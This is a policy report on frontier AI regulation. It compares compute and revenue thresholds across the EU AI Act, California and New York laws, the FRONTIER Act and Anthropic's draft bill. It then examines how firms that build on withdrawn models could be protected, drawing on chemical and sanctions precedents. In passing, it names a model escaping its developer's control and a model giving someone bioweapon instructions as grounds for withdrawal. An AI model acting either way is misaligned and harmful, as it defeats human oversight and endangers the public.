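The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's extra duties on risk assessment, incidents and cybersecurity. The Act has no revenue test, so a startup that trained such a model would have these duties too.

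California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on their spending on computation, but amendments replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

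Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the same revenue figure in a federal discussion draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, has three tiers instead. The lowest tier includes any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

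Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continually.

The bill would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois on these subjects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could do the same. The change would matter most to mid-sized developers. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $400 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over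 three years would be large only under the federal bill. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

Two other proposals use the lower threshold of 10²⁵. One is a framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, and the other is SB 27, the California pacing bill, which Lifland and colleagues describe.

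| Law or proposal | Computing line (FLOP) | Size test | Could officials use it to take a model off sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Yes |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over three years, in tiers | Yes |
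| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Yes |
| SB 27 | 10²⁵ | Over $1 billion in yearly frontier research spending | No |

### Would Anthropic's line catch startups?

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks said the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and Sacks argued in November that smaller developers would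 find the costs harder to absorb.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP would have duties only if it also met the revenue or spending test. A company spokesperson said the draft represents that framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the draft has the same scope, a startup with $50 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

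Sacks did write "eventually", and a fixed computing threshold does get cheaper to reach. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $20 million in 2026 and the price of computation halves every two years. The same run would cost $10 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2030. The dollar figures are hypothetical, but the rate is realistic. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computation a dollar buys on graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years, and about every two years for the chips most common in machine learning. At the slower rate, the run would cost about $6.6 million in 2030.

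Many startups could afford that, but few would have a reason to, because most build on models that others have trained. Even if prices halved every two years, it would be about 27 years before the contract-review company's $2,000 could buy 10²⁵ FLOP. The revenue test would not get easier to meet in the same way, since Anthropic wants the $500 million threshold adjusted for inflation.

Sacks's argument is stronger for successful application companies that start training large models of their own. The maker of Cursor, whose revenue has probably passed $500 million, could become one. But most Silicon Valley companies are not in this position, and those that are can afford an evaluator.

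Anthropic seems to have been more worried about critics on the other side. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to four criticisms about state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that would justify blocking, and updates. None of the four concerned the burden on startups.

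Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and said Anthropic was open to discussing the rest.

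### Firms that modify someone else's model

A company may fine-tune a model that already exceeds the computing threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the company as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For a model trained with 6×10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20,000 times the contract-review company's run of 10²¹ FLOP. A run that large would cost about $42 million, compared with $2,000 for the company's run.

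Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train the original model. If a company cannot find or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, still 3,300 times the company's run. The margin is much smaller for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, roughly where the Commission starts to count a model as general-purpose. The limit is then only 33 times the company's run, but a company that exceeded it would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

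The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the computation used in the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a small company downloads an open-weight model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10²¹, the total exceeds the threshold, although the company contributed only about one part in 200,000. The company is probably exempt, because the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has itself trained a frontier model or begun to. If a court disagreed, the company would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents for a model it did not make.

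SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have avoided this problem by making a company responsible for a model it had fine-tuned only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Congress could copy that rule or the EU's fraction.

### Exempt from the duties, but not from losing the model

An exemption would spare a downstream business few duties, because most of them would fall on its supplier anyway. The supplier can spread the cost over many customers. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, judging from Sacra's figures. If evaluations and paperwork cost it $50 million a year and it passed all of that on, its prices would rise by about 0.14%. A software company that spent $400,000 a year on API access would pay about $570 more.

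Under the invented figures used earlier, a forced move to another model would cost the same company $116,000. None of the thresholds protects it from that cost, because they depend on the size of the developer and its model. A company too small to be covered by any rule in the table can still lose its main product when one takes effect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a quick hearing. The Act's summary lists none of these rights for customers.

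Customers would still be better off than under the June 2026 directive, because each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. With a 45-day limit, the contract-review company could decide whether to adapt its product to a replacement or do without the model until it came back. If the order became final, the company might have to adapt the product anyway.

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer, users and the public, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft appears to be the only one of these American proposals that would require anyone to consider users before blocking a model.

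Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. This is a serious omission, since a dangerous model could hurt customers as well as the rest of the public. The draft would be fairer if the court had to weigh that harm too.

Mowshowitz would have the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. This is reasonable in a real emergency, but customers would get no warning. A court could still hear from them within days about how long the takedown order should last and whether it should cover every use of the model.

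Neither bill would clearly prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Cimino wrote that Anthropic's draft does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials only one way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Department could argue that an export control served another purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, partly based on how many businesses use it. If a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Act presumes that it has a high impact on the market. Widespread business use can therefore bring a model under stricter rules, but it doesn't give those businesses a right to notice.

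### Small developers with dangerous models

A small firm can build something dangerous. Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences led by the nonprofit Arc Institute, took roughly 2×10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below every threshold in the table. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data as a precaution, but no computing threshold required this. The FRONTIER Act might not cover a similar model, however large, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

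General-purpose models with a given level of ability also need less computation every year. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach the same performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 1.6×10²³ FLOP. The law article *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that such gains could make thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lenient at once, because cheaper chips bring more companies over it while better training methods let equally capable models stay under it.

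Anthropic raised this second problem when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. A threshold ten times lower would cover more of these models, but not Evo 2.

Capability tests would deal with the danger more directly, by checking, for instance, whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic suggests in its framework that legislators may need such a threshold later. But somebody has to run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a ten-person company that makes lease software cannot hire virologists to prove its product is harmless. It would make more sense to require tests only for models that use a lot of computation or that developers train on hazardous subjects.

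The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating companies rather than models, based on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or computation. Downstream businesses would benefit because they could fine-tune models without worrying about whose computation counts. But revenue and spending are poor measures of danger. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers cover only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because meeting either test is enough.

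SB 1047 set a minimum training cost of $100 million as well as a minimum of 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. If prices halved every two years, the same run would cost about $53 million after four years, and the bill would no longer have covered it. The cost minimum would have kept small firms exempt without any new decision, but it would also have exempted any dangerous models they trained.

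The FRONTIER Act provides for a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but officials could only raise them. They could therefore exempt companies that cheaper chips had brought over a threshold, but could not extend the rules to a small model that turned out to be dangerous. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Anthropic proposes reviewing thresholds at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia, government and civil society.

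The contract-review company could comment on any change under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires the usual notice-and-comment procedure, but it would have little reason to. If officials raised the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, the company would still be exempt, and the Commerce Secretary could still suspend the larger models its product runs on.

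## How could a restriction be phased in for firms that depend on a model?

If the contract-review company's supplier has to withdraw a model, the company needs either an older model that the supplier has promised to keep running or time to test a replacement. Governments have allowed such transitions when they banned pesticides, solvents, dealings with Russian oil companies and Russian antivirus software. Each transition allowed something they considered harmful to continue for longer.

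### Six tools and what they cost in safety

A rule can leave models already in service alone and apply only to later ones. This sacrifices little safety if the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet, but a lot if it comes from the model already on sale. Customers also need the developer to be allowed to repair the old model. Similarly, the chemicals provisions of the U.S. Code require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt replacement parts for complex goods designed before the agency publishes a ban, unless the parts add significantly to the risk.

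Advance notice delays the restriction for everyone, including anyone who wants to misuse the model. In the earlier example of a 30-day withdrawal rule, giving customers time to test a replacement would save them $1.6 billion. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, that saving justifies notice only when the delay raises the chance of disaster by less than 1.6 percentage points. Over 90 days of notice, that averages less than 0.02 points a day. A model that has been on sale for a year without serious trouble might meet that standard, but one that has just helped somebody make a biological weapon would not.

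A wind-down period is a narrower option that stops new business at once but gives existing customers some time to finish. A developer could refuse new accounts and cap each existing customer at its usual volume of requests. This would keep out newcomers, but not an attacker who already had an account.

An exemption for essential uses lets a few customers keep using the model after everyone else has stopped. The added risk depends on how many customers qualify and how well they protect their accounts, since a thief can get access to the model with one stolen account.

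A guaranteed fallback requires the developer to keep an older model available for a fixed time if it withdraws a newer one. This adds little safety risk unless the older model has the same flaw. Anthropic's older models could also do what officials objected to in Fable, so an order aimed at that ability could have removed the fallback as well.

Compensating customers does not require keeping a dangerous model in service, but officials who had to pay might hesitate to act, and customers who expected payment would have less reason to line up a second supplier. American law currently offers these customers little. During the First World War, the government took over a steelmaker's output, and a company with a contract to buy some of that steel asked to be paid for its loss. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1923, reasoning that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A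 company that loses API access because of an order to its supplier is in much the same position.

### Farmers who could not give up methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, sets dates for ending production of harmful chemicals and lets countries ask for exemptions. Under the general test in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even for an essential use, a country may produce more of the chemical only if users have done what they affordably can to reduce their use and emissions, and existing stocks are not enough.

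Farmers got an easier test for methyl bromide, a toxic gas that kills pests in soil. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative suited to the crop. Rich countries must also show that they have research programmes to develop and introduce substitutes. The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reviews the claim about alternatives, but the applicant country judges the market disruption itself.

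Rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, apart from exempt uses, and developing countries by 2015. For 2005, Australia, Canada, the European Community, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States asked for about 18,700 tonnes between them, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The treaty's members approved 86% of that, and 60% of the approved amount went to the United States. Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa applied after their own deadline arrived. The approved amounts, in tonnes, were:

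| Year | Exempted | Year | Exempted | Year | Exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.9 |

The final entry is for young strawberry plants in Canada, as UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions* (2024) records. No country applied in 2026.

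An exemption can therefore shrink to nothing. This one probably did because each approval covered a stated tonnage for one year, and applicants had to show each year that they still had no alternative. The figures somewhat overstate the system's success. American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the American exemption for the following year, and users could draw on such stocks while the exemptions fell. Applicants also asked for too much at first, and countries reported using only about 11,500 tonnes in 2005.

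The procedure was also slow. American users applied to the EPA, the government took their case to the other countries, and the EPA then issued a rule. Each round took up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. If a software company waited three years for permission to keep using a model, the developer would probably have retired the model by then.

A separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which means fumigating goods to kill pests before they travel, has no tonnage limit or end date. Producers made 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide under it in 2024, more than 2,000 times that year's critical-use amount, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026). The panel considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment, and reports that many countries still confuse pre-shipment treatment with quarantine. Users have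 had less need to look for substitutes because they don't have to reapply for the exemption.

### Thirty days for an oil company, 101 for antivirus software

When the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctions a company, it often gives that company's customers and partners time to end their dealings with it. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil on October 22, 2025, it also issued General License 126, which until November 21 allowed transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary to the wind down" of dealings with either company (as printed in *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2026)). Any payment to either company had to go into a frozen account, so neither could profit from the delay.

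Anyone whose dealings fit the description in a general licence can rely on it without applying, which suits a firm without lawyers. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic required individual licences instead.

Thirty days was too short for some of the people affected. Another OFAC licence let Lukoil stations outside Russia keep operating and drivers keep buying fuel there, also until November 21 at first. OFAC's *General License No. 128B* (2025) moved that date to April 29, 2026. According to OFAC, the wind-down deadline for Lukoil's international business moved from December 13 to January 17, and a later licence ran until July 25, 2026. The extensions protected bystanders, but companies that have seen a deadline move twice may not hurry to meet the next one.

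A ban on antivirus software is a closer match to the situation of API customers. On June 20, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying its software in the United States. Sales had to stop on July 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *US bans Russian antivirus software maker Kaspersky over national security concerns* (2024). But Kaspersky could keep sending updates to existing customers until September 29, 101 days after the announcement, to give them time to find alternatives (BIS's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024)). Customers could keep using the software after that date without penalty, at their own risk.

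BIS let Kaspersky software stay connected for more than three months, even though it believed the Russian government could use the software to collect Americans' data. Cutting off updates at once would have exposed the same computers to other attackers. The danger was also not new, as federal agencies had been removing Kaspersky products since 2017 and BIS had investigated for a long time before acting.

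Two years later, the same bureau restricted Fable with no transition period. It thought the threat was more urgent, but Fable's customers arguably needed time more than Kaspersky's did. Antivirus software stays on the customer's computer and gets less useful week by week without updates, whereas a model on the developer's servers becomes unavailable immediately.

### Exemptions with an end date

Section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA exempt a specific use of a chemical from a ban on any of three grounds, as set out in the U.S. Code:

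- the use is critical or essential, and no feasible safer alternative is available;
- complying would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure;
- the use has a substantial benefit for health, the environment or public safety, compared with the available alternatives.

The EPA has to publish its analysis of why the exemption is needed, set a time limit, and add whatever conditions are necessary to protect health and the environment. It can extend the exemption only by issuing another rule with a public justification. An exemption usually covers a use rather than a named company, so a small firm can benefit from one that a larger firm asked for.

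The act also protects users who get no exemption. Every ban must include "a reasonable transition period". When the EPA sets that period, it must consider the likely effect on small business and whether substitutes will be available by the time the ban starts. It can give different users different dates, but a ban normally has to begin within five years.

In December 2024 the EPA banned trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that causes cancer. Most uses were to end within a year. The exemptions last much longer, according to eCFR's *§ 751.325 Exemptions* (2026). Federal agencies and their contractors can clean rocket engines with TCE until December 2031, the armed forces can use it on ships until 2034, and makers of lead-acid battery separators have until 2044. Essential laboratory work can continue until 2074. A fifty-year exemption barely restricts laboratories, though they probably use little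 of the solvent.

Exempt users were supposed to protect their workers in return. But battery-separator makers and the chemical company PPG challenged those conditions, and the EPA has postponed them six times, most recently until the litigation ends (Federal Register (2026)), so the users have kept their exemptions without having to meet the conditions. The EPA has also delayed compliance dates for two other solvents (EPA's *Perchloroethylene (PCE) and Carbon Tetrachloride (CTC)* (2026)).

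Conditions are easy to postpone because everyone who has to comply with them wants the delay, while the workers at risk are scattered and have to go to court. If hospitals could keep using a restricted model on condition that somebody monitored every request, the monitoring could be postponed in the same way. Legislators could prevent this by making the exemption end automatically whenever its conditions are not in force.

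### What API customers are promised now

Developers give notice when they retire a model for their own reasons. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI published a shutdown date for each model and often allowed about three months. In April 2025, for example, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from the API on July 14. Google's cloud service listed retirement dates for stable versions of Gemini about a year after their release, but Google reserved the right to drop preview versions with two weeks' notice. Developers revise these policies often, so a business should check the current ones.

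Sixty days is enough for the contract-review company if it starts promptly, because the 160 hours of engineering in the earlier example would take one person four weeks. Two weeks would be enough only if two people worked on nothing else, which is a good reason for a small firm not to build its main product on a preview version.

Those promises do not cover withdrawals the law requires. Under Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025, the company could suspend service if the law prohibited it from supplying the customer. It promised only to make reasonable efforts to give notice and accepted no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's terms allowed suspension to comply with the law or to prevent a security risk. Google's cloud terms allowed immediate suspension when Google reasonably believed the law required it.

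Customers could not negotiate these clauses away, because no supplier can promise to disobey the law. A large customer might still negotiate a fallback model, a refund of prepaid credit, or continued access to its stored files, but the contract-review company has to accept the standard terms. It will get notice of a government-ordered withdrawal only if the law that authorises the order requires notice.

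| Precedent or policy | Time allowed | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rosneft and Lukoil, 2025 | 30 days | Winding down existing dealings |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | 101 days | Updates for existing customers |
| TCE, 2024 | Up to a year for most uses, 7 to 50 years for exempt ones | Continued use |
| Anthropic's retirement policy, 2025 | At least 60 days | Models it chose to retire |
| Developers' suspension clauses, 2025 | None guaranteed | Withdrawals required by law |

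### Rushing to beat the deadline

One objection to notice periods is that a developer warned of a training pause would start its next large run early. By the earlier estimate of the H100's speed, 100,000 of these chips could perform about 2×10²⁶ operations in two months, twice the threshold in California's SB 53. Frontier developers have more chips than that, and newer ones. Two months' notice could therefore let them train another generation of models, which the pause was meant to prevent. Advance notice of a release gate could likewise lead a developer to launch a model before it had finished testing.

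A restriction can take effect on different dates for developers and their customers. A training pause can bind developers on the day the government announces it, because their customers do not need the training to continue. Models already on sale that day can stay on sale, while any model released later has to meet the new release requirements. The battery-separator exemption similarly covers only plants that were already using TCE before February 18, 2025. That date came two months after the EPA published the rule, but the delay matters little because a newcomer would have to build a factory. A rule on models would need a cut-off no later than the announcement, because anyone can open an API account in minutes.

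Phasing in a restriction on separate dates does not solve the problem when the model on sale is itself dangerous. Customers told that the model would be withdrawn in 30 days might collect as many answers as they could, and some might use them to train a copy. Attackers would also rush to use the model before the deadline. Usage limits would slow the copying, but an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

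### Exemptions that outgrow the rule

The worry that exemptions will undermine a rule is justified for quarantine fumigation with methyl bromide, but not for the pesticide's critical uses, which declined. A restriction on frontier models could include the features that caused that decline: a cap on total use, a short term for each exemption, an outside body that looks for alternatives, and a requirement that applicants look for them too. Alternatives to a model appear much faster than alternatives to a pesticide, so an exemption for a model could reasonably last six months.

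Requiring firms to apply for an exemption every year favours those with staff to write the applications. Officials could instead exempt a whole category of use, such as software that emergency services rely on, and let every firm that fits it use the exemption without applying, as with OFAC's general licences. They would need to define the category narrowly, because many AI companies could describe their product as important to health or safety, and some would hire lawyers to help them make that case.

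### When a model cannot wait 90 days

If a model is helping people make weapons or is escaping its developer's control, customers should not get 90 or even 30 days' notice before it is restricted. By the calculation above, even a few days' notice can do more harm than it prevents, so keeping the period short, as supporters of notice sometimes suggest, may not solve the problem.

The chemicals law allows faster action against imminent hazards. The EPA asks a federal court to act, and the court can order a recall at once. It can also order the manufacturer to warn known purchasers and to replace the product or buy it back. A law on frontier models could likewise require notice in most cases and let officials skip it only if they showed a judge, within a day or two of the order, why they could not wait. Customers would still lose the model without warning in a real emergency, but officials would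 find it harder to treat every case as one.

Some rules allow a banned substance to be used in an emergency. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency if it notifies the treaty's secretariat, which reviews the case afterwards with the expert panel. NASA may use TCE when it has to act within 15 days to protect people, missions, property or the environment, and must explain its choice to the EPA within 15 working days. A hospital or a team fighting a cyberattack might use a withdrawn model on similar terms. This is reasonable if the danger comes from misuse by other people, but makes no sense if it comes from the model's own behaviour, because the developer would have to keep the model running.

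| Tool | Scheduled training pause | Emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued service | Works, if the developer can still fix flaws | Fails |
| Advance notice | Works for customers, but developers should get none | Fails |
| Wind-down period | Rarely needed | Works only for fetching stored files while the model is off |
| Essential-use exemption | Rarely needed | Possible for a few supervised users, if the danger is misuse |
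| Fallback model | Useful if a retirement falls during the pause | Works, if the older model lacks the flaw |
| Compensation | Hard to justify, since no product stops working | Works, but only afterwards |

### One clinic-software firm, twice

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. Its clients are 300 small clinics, which each pay $500 a month and see 40 patients a day. The software runs on one frontier model.

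On March 1 the government announces a one-year pause on training larger models, starting that day. The clinics notice no change, but the firm has an urgent problem because its developer had planned to retire the model in June and replace it with one that it can no longer train. A fallback rule would solve this by requiring the developer to keep offering the old model, with security fixes, until three months after a successor goes on sale. The developer would have to keep running the old model, but customers would be paying for it.

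The firm had also planned to launch a tool for insurance claims that needed the next model. If 100 clinics would have paid $100 a month for it, a year's delay costs the firm $120,000 in sales. The firm should not expect compensation for those sales, because the developer might have launched the next model late anyway.

Suppose instead that officials must order the model shut off without notice because it has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon. The firm could ask for an essential-use exemption on health grounds, but it would fail the test in either the treaty or the chemicals law because doctors can type their own notes. If that takes six minutes a patient, the 300 clinics lose 1,200 hours a day, or 12,000 hours over the ten working days the firm needs to test another model.

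A fallback that the firm had already tested could be running the same evening. If the older model makes more mistakes and doctors spend two extra minutes correcting each note, the clinics lose 4,000 hours over the same ten days instead of 12,000. Testing the fallback every quarter, at 20 hours per test and $100 an hour, would cost the firm $8,000 a year. If the order covered everything its developer sold, the firm would need a fallback from a different supplier, and it would have to sign the agreement on patient data with any new supplier in advance.

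The developer could refund the firm's unused credit and let it download its stored files without turning the model back on. The clinics have no contract with the developer, but they could ask the firm to refund two weeks of their subscription, about $250 each. That would cover only a small part of the cost of the 13 hours of doctors' time that each clinic lost even with the fallback.

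## What permanent seat, office or procedure could represent them?

The clinic-software firm will get a fallback model or three months' notice only if somebody asks for it before officials or developers settle the terms. The firm can't know when they will do that, so it would need someone whose permanent job is to ask. This could be a board member, a public official, a paid lawyer or a panel drawn by lot.

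Any such arrangement depends on who chooses the representative, who pays, what the representative may see, and whether anyone has to answer. The European Commission appoints most members of the EU's AI advisory forum, so it can leave out people who would annoy it. ACT speaks for small developers with money that comes mostly from Apple. Customers lost Fable because of an Amazon report they had never read. And people who answer a developer's survey cannot make the developer respond. The existing models do well on some of these tests and badly on others:

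| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | What it may see | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-firm seats at FINRA, the brokers' regulator | Small brokerage firms | The industry | What the rest of the board sees | The holder has a vote |
| State utility advocate | Usually state officials | Usually utilities, through customers' bills | Utilities' confidential figures | Yes, and the advocate can appeal |
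| Paid participant in California | Nobody, as groups put themselves forward | Utilities, through customers' bills | Much the same | Yes |
| Small-business committee at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC | The SEC | Mostly public information | Yes, with a public statement |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery | The organiser | What the organiser provides | Only if the organiser promises to |

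### Three seats for 2,847 firms

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The SEC, a federal agency, oversees it. FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to the notice for its 2026 board election (FINRA, 2026). One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry, and the rest are "public" members. Of the ten industry seats, three go to small firms (up to 150 registered staff), one to mid-size firms, and three to large firms (500 or more). FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public members to outnumber industry members.

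FINRA had 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones in April 2026, so each small-firm seat on its board represented 949 firms and each large-firm seat represented 52. An older post on BrokeAndBroker, a blog critical of FINRA, calls this gerrymandering and complains that no small-firm member sat on the committee that nominates candidates. Counting firms exaggerates the unfairness, because one large broker may serve millions of investors. Still, the three small-firm members cannot win a vote by themselves. They do receive the board's papers and can object before their colleagues have made up their minds.

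Small firms control who gets FINRA's small-firm seat. A candidate the nominating committee has not chosen can stand with signatures from 3% of eligible firms, which in 2026 meant 86 small firms. The committee nominated nobody for the seat that year and left it to petitioners. In July, FINRA announced that member firms had elected Jay Gettenberg, who runs a small brokerage. Small firms also have an advisory committee. Member firms elect part of it, and the board appoints the rest (FINRA, 2025).

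This model suits downstream businesses poorly because FINRA's small firms are brokers, the companies it regulates. Their equivalent in AI would be small developers. The contract-review company is like an investor who buys through a broker. Investors don't elect any board members, so they have to rely on the public members, whom the board itself appoints.

### The testing body that Demis Hassabis proposed

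In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body, modelled on FINRA, that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

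It could therefore decide whether a model goes on sale and how fast the next one arrives, the two things the contract-review company most needs to know. Hassabis does not mention customers. The essay suggests a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives, with most of the money coming from industry. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent experts would hold a majority and that industry and government would also have representatives. "Industry" could include a company that buys models, but nothing suggests that Hassabis had such a company in mind.

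An organisation would qualify for membership as a "Frontier Lab" if its model scored high enough on benchmarks. Models below that level, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt from the tests. These rules give no place to a company that develops no model. The open-source representative might help firms that run open-weight models, but only incidentally, because developers of open models have their own interests.

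Some analysts raised this problem at once. The Taiwanese news report *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) quotes a strategist at Tribeca Softtech who expects the standards to reflect the regulated companies' interests, because members tend to dominate working groups. An analyst at Greyhound Research worries that tests led by the US government would favour intelligence and industrial policy over what business customers care about, such as privacy, reliability and liability. But the chief information officer of Acceligence likes the idea as a buyer, because a trusted standard would give company boards something to cite when they approve a purchase. Both views can be right, since a customer can benefit from a test without having a say in it.

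Hassabis's version would at least answer to the government, unlike the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now creating. OpenAI confirmed the project in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would set standards for testing, incident reports and certifying auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers are still unclear.

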